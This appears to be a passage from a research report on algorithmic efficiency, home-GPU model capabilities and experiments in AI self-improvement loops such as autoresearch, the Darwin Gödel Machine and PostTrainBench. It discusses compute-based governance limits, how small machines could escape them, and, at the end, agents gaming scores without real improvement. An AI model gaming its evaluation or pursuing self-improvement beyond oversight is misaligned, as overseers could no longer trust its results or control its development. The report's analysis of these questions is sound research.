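Cunningham and colleagues also report that the time needed to train a network to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this seems to contradict the finding that progress at small scale has been only about 1.5-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues cite no source for the number, but it matches an estimate of 707 by their co-author Parker Whitfill. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes that estimate as a speedup on fixed hardware, so faster chips do not explain it. The estimate does include software that gets more operations per second out of the same chip, such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, which moves less data in and out of memory. Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually count operations, so they leave such improvements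 out.

Whitfill's rate is 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year if we count only operations, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The annual rate is very close to the 1.58-fold that Gundlach gives for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, so most of the conflict disappears.

The remaining factor of about 20 comes from using the chip better, but even this gain is partly due to hardware. An H100 has special circuits that do 16-bit matrix arithmetic about fifteen times as fast as the rest of the chip does 32-bit arithmetic. A program that uses only 32-bit arithmetic leaves those circuits idle. Rewriting the program to use them counts as a software improvement, although chip designers did much of the work. Gundlach compares the costs of training on the machines people used and counts the improvement in chips separately. He finds only a 2.25-fold gain of this kind up to 2024, and thinks the true gain could be close to nothing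 because the cost data are so rough.

Another well-known figure includes the effect of better hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years. OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Karpathy spent $73 to train a model for about three hours on eight H100 chips, and it scored higher on a set of 22 tests. Gundlach calculates that a dollar bought about eleven times as much peak computing in 2024 as in 2019, which leaves a factor of about 55 in the 600-fold drop for everything else.

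| What fell between 2019 and 2026 | Total | Yearly | Includes better chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-2-level test scores | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | Yes |
| The same, after removing cheaper chips | about 55-fold | 1.8-fold | No |
| Time to GPT-2's loss on a fixed machine | about 700-fold | 2.5-fold | Only through software that uses their new features |
| Operations needed for GPT-2's loss | about 30-fold | 1.6-fold | No |

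Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 would take one RTX 5090 about five days at the same efficiency, so a hobbyist can now repeat at home what OpenAI did with a small cluster in 2019. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but could not do research, so this is still far from self-improvement.

### A contest on one server

Much of the recent evidence about GPT-2 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter network to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. A machine with eight H100s is the largest that this report counts as ordinary hardware. According to METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

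That works out at more than sixfold a year, but most of the gain came from research done elsewhere. METR sorted the records by where the idea came from, with help from an AI model. Ideas taken directly from papers and code libraries account for a factor of 6.7, and adaptations of existing work for another 3.0. Ideas invented in the contest, which used a small machine, account for only 1.6.

Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later records. But the contest also rewards tricks that work only at one model size, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has pointed out that some of the winning changes are unlikely to help larger models.

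### Do ideas tested on small models carry over?

Some improvements found on a single server also help in a data centre. The invention among the first 20 records was an optimiser called Muon, which Chinese developers later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The contest's methods also gave nearly the same speedup on a network of 1.5 billion parameters as on the original one of 124 million.

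Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable algorithmic advances need a lot of computing power to pay off. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a developer has a lot of computing power. They tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, where three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Using earlier research, they estimated that the transformer, a compute-dependent advance, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain for large models.

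Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain. The team based its classification partly on which methods appeared in large models, not on tests at several scales, so the exact share is unreliable. One of its examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. The team found that it did not improve training, so this example is weak evidence about whether small experiments can identify better ways to train.

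The transformer is a surprising example of an idea whose benefits depend on scale, because they can be seen even in small experiments. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in a run that would take a home computer a few seconds, and its advantage grew from one small run to the next. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an older data-centre model, so one RTX 5090 could repeat them in roughly two weeks. Chan and colleagues' imaginary researcher with one graphics card would probably not have given up on the transformer, at least if they had tested it at several sizes.

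Such a test is easier to run when you already know which design won. In 2017 a lone researcher would have had to choose the transformer from many candidates and tune each one fairly. They would have known that its advantage was growing, but not whether it would keep growing over another million-fold increase in computing power.

Extrapolation has misled well-equipped researchers too. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used many training runs to work out how to divide extra computing between a bigger model and more text. They recommended putting too much into the model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this two years later. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models, but also to not counting some parameters and to an unsuitable training schedule. Better experiments on the same machines might have caught some of the error.

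Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other improvements work only on models that are already fairly capable. Epoch AI gives the example of training models to reason at length before they answer, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. For a small machine, this second problem is more serious than a misleading trend, because small experiments may show no trend at all.

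Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though rising costs mean they can afford fewer experiments near the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. These points can both be true, and they suggest that research needs experiments much smaller than the largest ones but still far too big for a home computer. How much smaller is unclear because companies publish little about their experiments.

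Josephson gives the example of DeepSeek. Restrictions on chip exports pushed the company towards efficient methods, and the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But an eight-chip server would take 40 years to provide that much computing, so hardware that is "constrained" in this sense is still far from ordinary.

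### How much of the progress is better data?

Most of these studies compare algorithms, but developers have also changed their training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that changes in data explain most "algorithmic" progress, and Epoch AI considers his case strong. Early developers used raw text from the web, while later ones filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. Companies also buy training data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

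Distillation shows how large the effect of better data can be. DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold with hardly any change to the algorithm. Better data could also explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

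Gundlach is less convinced. Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense with 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, compared with an estimated 100 billion in the original training. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Gundlach thinks better text by itself was worth only a factor of two to four, and that the rest came from using text more sensibly. The filtered text may also have resembled the test. He finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, where suitable training material makes a bigger difference.

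The GPT-2 contest holds the data fixed, so its figures exclude gains from better data. Gundlach adds an allowance for better data and better use of it, which raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. So small models have improved faster than the ablations suggest, if their owners can get the new data.

Data is the most portable kind of progress because anyone can download a good data set, but preparing one is harder to do on ordinary hardware. A graphics card can run a model that filters or writes text, but it would take a very long time to filter trillions of tokens, and a model can distil knowledge only from a teacher model that already has it. An AI on a home computer could start from everything others had published. To go further, it would have to make training data from which it could learn something new, which is easiest in fields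 such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

### From GPT-4 to a graphics card

The competing estimates of the rate of progress imply very different dates for when a home computer could train a capable model from scratch. One RTX 5090 running at peak speed would need about 3,200 years to repeat GPT-4's training run, so software would have to become about 3,200 times as efficient for the run to take one year.

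| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from GPT-4's release in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Small training runs, operations only | 17 | 2040 |
| 2.1-fold | Extrapolation to large runs, 2012–2023 | 11 | 2034 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, by loss | 7 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | Best guess for all training | 3.5 | 2026 |

The date in the last row has already arrived, yet nobody is known to have trained a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch on one graphics card. This is only weak evidence against the rate, since few people would use a card for a year to try, and cards run well below peak speed in real training. But the tenfold figure also relies on gains from distillation and on methods that work best with far more computing power. For somebody with only one card and no larger model to distill from, the rows with slower rates are a safer guide.

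## What a home computer can run today

Anyone who owns an RTX 5090 graphics card can download and run a better model than GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 31 per cent. It lists Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits on the card, at 71 per cent.

### What fits on one card

Two sums settle most of what a card can run:

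memory needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The working memory holds intermediate results for every token so far, so it grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for supporting software. That leaves about 23 GB of the RTX 5090's 32 GB, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Models that reason before they answer often write 20,000 tokens on one question. The working memory then takes 16 GB, and the limit drops to about 25 billion parameters unless the software compresses the intermediate results.

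Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is an example of a 30-billion-parameter model. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a version of about 19.5 GB, which is larger than the 15 GB that 4 bits per parameter would give because some parts are stored at higher precision. The card can hold this version with 12 GB to spare and read it about 90 times per second, which limits a single stream to about 90 tokens per second. At that maximum speed, generating the 500,000 tokens assumed for one researcher's working day would take about an hour and a half.

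A leading open-weight model is far too big to fit in the memory of one home graphics card. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, as Willison notes. At about 4 bits per parameter it takes up 540 GB, which would fill the memory of seventeen RTX 5090 cards. Even at one bit per parameter it would need four cards. Someone with one card could leave the parameters on a solid-state drive and read the 17 GB needed for each token. A fast drive reads perhaps 10 GB per second, so generating a researcher's daily output would take around ten days.

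An eight-chip server can hold Kimi K2 Thinking, but not Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,500 GB at the same precision.

### What smaller models lose

Quantization means storing parameters with fewer bits. A common method divides the parameters into small blocks, stores one scale factor per block, and rounds each parameter to one of the 16 levels that 4 bits allow. The scale factors take a little space, so Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5. Quality usually falls only slightly at 4 bits, but the loss grows quickly with fewer bits, since 2 bits allow only four levels. Most published scores come from copies running in data centres, often at higher precision, so a home user may get slightly worse results.

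Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's skill at reasoning and using tools, but the small model can store fewer facts. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured this difference in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). On its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at medium effort both scored 42. However, on a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, a version with 397 billion parameters scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. A search engine or a downloaded library would make up for some of the missing knowledge, but it is hard to look up a method without knowing that it exists.

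A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic and the number of parameters read per token, but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. The Qwen3.5 family illustrates this tradeoff for a home user. The speeds in the table are upper limits from the formula above.

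| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters used per token | Size at about 4 bits | Top speed on one RTX 5090 | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, dense | 27 billion | 15 GB | about 120 tokens per second | 42 |
| 35 billion, mixture | 3 billion | 19 GB | about 1,100 tokens per second | 37 |
| 122 billion, mixture | 10 billion | 66 GB | does not fit | 42 |
| 397 billion, mixture | 17 billion | 214 GB | does not fit | 45 |

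The dense model makes the best use of limited memory, while the small mixture scores five points lower but has a speed limit nine times as high. Companies with data centres have plenty of memory and want to reduce the cost of each token, so they have good reason to build large mixtures that no home computer can hold.

### How long the frontier takes to reach one card

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a model that fits on one consumer graphics card takes to match the best model in the world. It set a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, the previous top card, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best scores within those limits and another to the best scores overall, and measured the average time between the two lines.

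The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broader test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

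Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since users there write their own questions, which are harder to prepare for. But small models' scores on LM Arena were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Some of the catching up came from the larger card. The two highest-scoring small models on GPQA Diamond that could run on an RTX 5090 were too large for the older card. But the RTX 5090 has been on sale since January 2025, and PC Gamer's *2026 is shaping up to be one of the worst years ever* (2026) reports a rumour that NVIDIA's next gaming cards will not appear before January 2027. The models that the RTX 5090 can run have improved a great deal since its release. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, scores 10 on the April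 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, and Gemma 4 31B scores 39. Gemma 4 still scores 32 when it answers without reasoning first, so most of the improvement does not depend on longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's later data allow a rough update. Its Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model that Alibaba hosts online, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025, scored 144.6, so the Qwen model was about eleven months behind. Its score is uncertain enough that the true lag could be under six months or over a year.

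The shorter lag that people often quote is for all open-weight models, including many that need a server. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It counted a model as having caught up if its score was not clearly lower, given the uncertainty. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

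The lag in hacking ability is similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would fill thirteen RTX 5090 cards.

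| Models compared with the frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on one consumer card, to August 2025 | Three benchmark measures | 6 to 7 months |
| Fit on one consumer card, to August 2025 | People's votes on LM Arena | 12 months |
| One 35-billion-parameter model, February 2026 | ECI | about 11 months |
| Open-weight models of any size, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models of any size, mid to late 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

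### What the best small models can do

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on the card at 4 bits. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index at the time. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" because it was one point behind GLM-5.2 and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and trailed only a few closed models and Kimi K3, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

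By November, only Nanbeige4.3-33B had passed Qwen3.8 27B among models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, by 306 points to 303 on another overall scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. But Artificial Analysis had also switched its Intelligence Index to harder tests, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. The individual results in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* show how much the model's score depends on the choice of test.

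| Kind of task | Older test | Newer, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 79.8% | Terminal-Bench 4.1: 5.6% |
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 1.1: 34.2% | FrontierCode-AA 2.0: 14.9% |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam: 33.9% | HLE-Diamond: 15.3% |
| Research-level physics | CritPt: 5.4% | CritPt v2, hard subset: 4.0% |
| Scientific research in a terminal | | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1: 0.5% |

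Test designers replace a benchmark once the leading models do too well on it, so low scores on the new ones are partly by design. But a model that completes one in two hundred scientific research tasks is a poor candidate for running a research programme by itself. It scored close to much larger models in August, probably in part because the tests used then no longer separated good models from better ones.

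On the ECI, which gives a wider comparison with the frontier, the small Qwen model from February now scores 144 and the best model of any kind scores 173, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 29-point gap is about two years of progress. Part of that gap opened after the small model's release, and newer small models such as Qwen3.8 27B have presumably closed some of it.

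Small models also need long reasoning to get these results. Qwen3.8 27B scores only 10 on the current Intelligence Index with its reasoning switched off. At its highest reasoning setting, it generated 128 million tokens to complete the tests, which would take an RTX 5090 about twelve days in a single stream. A data centre can run thousands of copies at once, but someone with one card has to choose between long reasoning and many attempts.

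### Where the ability came from

A home computer can run these models because somebody else has already trained them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fits easily on an RTX 5090, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At peak speed, the same card would need 87 years to repeat the run, an eight-chip server a little over two years, and one of the largest data centres about nine minutes.

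The lag of 6 to 12 months measures how quickly large developers produce good small models and release them for free. If they stopped, home users could keep the models they had but would have no new ones to download. If a model in a data centre became able to automate AI research, a version for home computers might follow within a year or so, but larger models would already have been at work for most of that year. A home computer would have a better chance of being first if something held back data centres but not small machines.

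Rules that count chips or training compute could have that effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The run that produced gpt-oss-20b used about half the permitted compute, and a cluster of 16 H100s could repeat it in about 13 months at peak speed. As algorithms improve, the same limits would allow more capable models each year, and neither limit stops anyone from running a model they have already downloaded. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient algorithms. One objection is that this would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but finding two people working on an algorithm with a graphics card in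 a spare room would require intrusive surveillance.

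## Experiments with self-improving programs on small machines

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that improve software in a loop. A large language model proposes a change, a computer runs the changed software and scores it, and the loop keeps the change if the score goes up. Many of these loops need only one chip for testing, and at least one has run on an RTX 5090.

### One loop on a home computer

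Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is about as simple as such a loop can be. It has three main files. The first prepares the training text and does the scoring, and the AI agent must not change it. The second contains a small language model and its training code, all of which the agent may rewrite. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by a person.

The New Guard, a little-known website, describes a three-hour run on an RTX 5090 with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as the agent. A round works like this:

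1. Claude proposes a change to the training code. One proposal was to double the network's width, from 256 to 512.
2. Claude edits the file, and the card trains the new network for exactly five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how many bits the network needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Fewer bits mean better predictions.
4. If the score has improved, Claude keeps the edit and starts the next round from there. If not, it restores the old version.

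Claude ran 33 experiments and kept 7 of the changes. The score fell by 3.5 per cent to 1.1001 bits per byte, which implies a starting score of about 1.14. The wider network helped, as did higher learning rates, which make each adjustment during training larger. Deeper networks did worse because they completed fewer training steps in five minutes. They might have done best with an hour each, so some of the changes the loop kept may only suit five-minute runs on that particular card.

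*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped, and that applying all 20 to a larger network cut its training time by 11 per cent. The agent worked on a 12-layer network and the larger one had 24 layers, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The time to train the larger network to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on Karpathy's leaderboard, which uses a server with eight H100 chips. So the improvements carried over, at least to a network that is still very small by current standards.

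A second round cut the training time to 1.65 hours, Karpathy explained in a forum exchange (achierius and Karpathy, 2026). Before that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest described earlier. The agent found some changes to the network's design as well as new settings. The second gain was slightly smaller than the first, and the agent had help from a person who knew where to look. If every round took off another tenth, halving the training time would take about seven rounds.

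Kahn also reports the complaint that this is just AutoML, the automatic tuning that large companies have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods are far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The agent could do all of this, but it mostly adjusted settings, and an ordinary tuning program might have found many of those adjustments too.

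The potential gains depend a lot on how well tuned the model already is. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 per cent improvement after only 37 experiments on one of his company's models, which had presumably been tuned less than Karpathy's.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The agent in autoresearch improves a much smaller model but does not change itself. Other researchers have applied the same loop to the agent's own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of itself once it could prove that the change would improve its performance. Useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a workable version until capable language-model agents arrived, and that later systems replace the proof with a test.

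The Self-Taught Optimizer, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2023), was an early example. They wrote a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for several better versions of another program and returns the one that scores best. Then they had the improver improve itself, while the language model stayed the same. With GPT-4, later versions were better at improving other programs, and some used search strategies that the first version lacked. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver tended to get worse.

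That is a small-scale example of the difference between Yudkowsky's chain reaction and his fizzle, and it suggests that the loop works only with a model above some minimum ability. Models that fit on an RTX 5090 now do much better than GPT-4 on many tests, so a hobbyist could probably repeat the whole experiment at home.

The best-known successor is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It began with one coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a program that let the model run commands and edit files. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how it worked. The system kept an archive of agents and picked a parent from it in each of 80 rounds, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied records of its performance, proposed a new feature and edited its own program to add it. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks,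 and the more promising agents went on to 50 and then 200.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Among other things, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the price of eleven RTX 5090 cards.

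Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is some of the best evidence that self-improvement can build on itself, since the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements.

But the language model was frozen, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out. Only the program around it changed, and better tools can improve a given model's performance only up to a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to nearly full marks within two years. So developers raised scores on this test much more by training new models in data centres than the Darwin Gödel Machine did by rewriting the program around an old one.

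More recent systems use better search methods. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that scores well can still produce weak descendants. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), agents in earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. Its own agents first compare results across tasks and lineages. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go further and let the program edit the procedure it uses to edit itself. All of these systems still depend on a language model that somebody else trained.

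### Agents that improve training on one chip or server

Other experiments test whether agents can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and usually compare them with people. RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, has seven research problems that each need at most six H100 chips. One is to find the best settings for a large training run by experimenting only with small ones. With two hours per attempt, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents' scores levelled off much sooner than the experts' did. Those agents are now two years old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

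The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) tests whether an agent given the code of one NanoGPT speed record can match the next. The best agents recovered only 46 per cent of the human speedup, even with hints about what people had changed.

Agents have since contributed to the real contest. METR counts four records up to March 2026 that credit both an AI agent and a person. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but found them similar to those behind other recent records. METR does not know how much computing power the agents used, how many attempts failed or how much the people helped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a later automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reports that its agents beat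 its human baseline.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task on similar hardware in *PostTrainBench*. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 to raise a base language model's score on one of seven tests. The models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The agent could use the internet but was given no starter code or training data.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a raw Gemma model to write short programs. It found a public data set, wrote a training script and started training on 203,000 examples, but the run timed out. It cut the number to 20,000, fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running, and then trained again on 30,000. The Gemma model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent in a little over nine hours.

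The table gives weighted averages over all the models and tests. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which followed the same rules.

| What was scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5 |
| After training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Raw models with a few examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1 |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
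| After training by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| The developers' own finished versions | 51.1 |

The agents are getting better quickly, but the fourth row is a reason for caution. A raw model that was simply shown some examples scored higher than models Opus 4.5 had spent ten hours training. Rank and colleagues expected scores of around 30 to come fairly easily, because raw models lose many points by answering in the wrong format and an agent can train that out of them. They thought scores of 50 or more would probably take stronger or new methods. Opus 4.8 has only just passed the level they expected to come easily. On competition mathematics, the models it trained average 11 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the developers' versions.

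The agents can outperform a developer's own finished model on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's finished version. However, the agent only had to improve the model's score on this one test, while Google had built a general assistant.

Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's were still improving at ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, the agents often stopped before ten. The agents nearly always used the standard method of training on examples of good answers, and spent their time on data and settings. The benchmark does not test whether their recipes would work on models larger than 4 billion parameters.

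Anthropic's training-code task has produced the most dramatic figures. Each new Claude model gets a program that trains a small language model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's system cards, the program runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

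Every Claude model started from the same slow program, so the rise from 3 to 52 measures how much better Anthropic's models became between the two tests, not self-improvement, and Anthropic trained those models in data centres. A 52-fold gain also can't be repeated many times, because the processor limits how fast a program can run. The tricks may also be of little use in a data centre, where chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips.

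### The hardware outside the loop

The next table lists the machine that tests the changes separately from the model that proposes them. In every case, the model ran in a data centre and did not change during the loop.

| Experiment | What changes | Machine that tests the changes | Model that proposes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Ordinary processor | GPT-4 |
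| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | Ordinary processors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Autoresearch at home | A small model's training code | One RTX 5090 | Claude Opus |
| PostTrainBench | A small model's parameters | One H100 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others |
| Anthropic's training-code task | A small model's training code | Ordinary processor | Each new Claude model |

The home computer running autoresearch did at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in three hours of testing changes proposed by Claude Opus. Anthropic does not publish Opus's training compute, but if it was as much as Grok 4's, training Opus took over 200 million times as much computation as testing its changes.

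Attributing all of that to one hobbyist is harsh, since millions of people share the same model. The cost of running the model is easier to assign. Rank and colleagues paid $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6 to attempt all 28 combinations of model and test, or about $21 to $27 for each. Renting the H100 for ten hours costs $25 to $30. Running Opus 4.6 in a data centre therefore made up nearly half the cost of an experiment that nominally ran on one chip. OpenAI's models were much cheaper, at under $35 for the whole set.

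Training data can also hide a dependence on large computers. Agents in PostTrainBench downloaded public collections of examples, many of them written by larger models. The small model was therefore learning partly by distillation, even though the training itself used no large model.

To run the proposing model as well, the owner of a small machine would need an open-weight model, and those that Rank and colleagues tested did poorly. GLM-5 scored 13.9, Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2, slightly below the raw models it was supposed to improve. None of these fits on a single graphics card. *TrainExplorer* used the newer GLM-5.2, which takes about 410 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Six of the eight chips in an H100 server could hold it, leaving two for experiments. Such a server could run the entire loop by itself, using a model that somebody else had trained.

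A home computer could load a model to propose a change, then unload it to run the test. If Qwen3.8 27B wrote 20,000 tokens per proposal at 120 tokens per second, each proposal would take under three minutes, less than the five minutes of training that follow. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle. The quality of the proposals is a bigger worry, because this model scored very low on the scientific research tasks mentioned in the previous section.

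### Does any experiment close the loop?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a newly improved agent may make the next improvement, so the agent's program can improve recursively. SICA, another coding agent, also edits its own entire program. Neither system changes the language model that does the reasoning.

In PostTrainBench, Opus does change a language model, but that model has at most 4 billion parameters and could not take over from Opus. The same was true in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model. For self-improvement to continue on a single machine, a model would have to train itself, or a successor of similar size, and the result would have to be better at training the next one.

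One round of self-improvement is physically possible on a home computer. A graphics card has too little memory to train a large model in full, but QLoRA stores the model at 4 bits per parameter and trains only a small set of added parameters. This way, a 27-billion-parameter model can just fit on an RTX 5090. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training of the same model as a way to avoid waiting for long training runs, but consider it unclear how far that could go. Because QLoRA trains so few parameters, it may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in its original training.

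AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to choose among them. It sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it had helped to produce its own successor. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of this feedback loop takes months. Each round also needs a data centre to train the next Gemini model, and testing a single proposal can take around 100 hours of computing.

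### Better scores without better programs

These loops depend on the score, so if an agent finds a way to raise it without improving anything, the loop keeps the change and builds on it.

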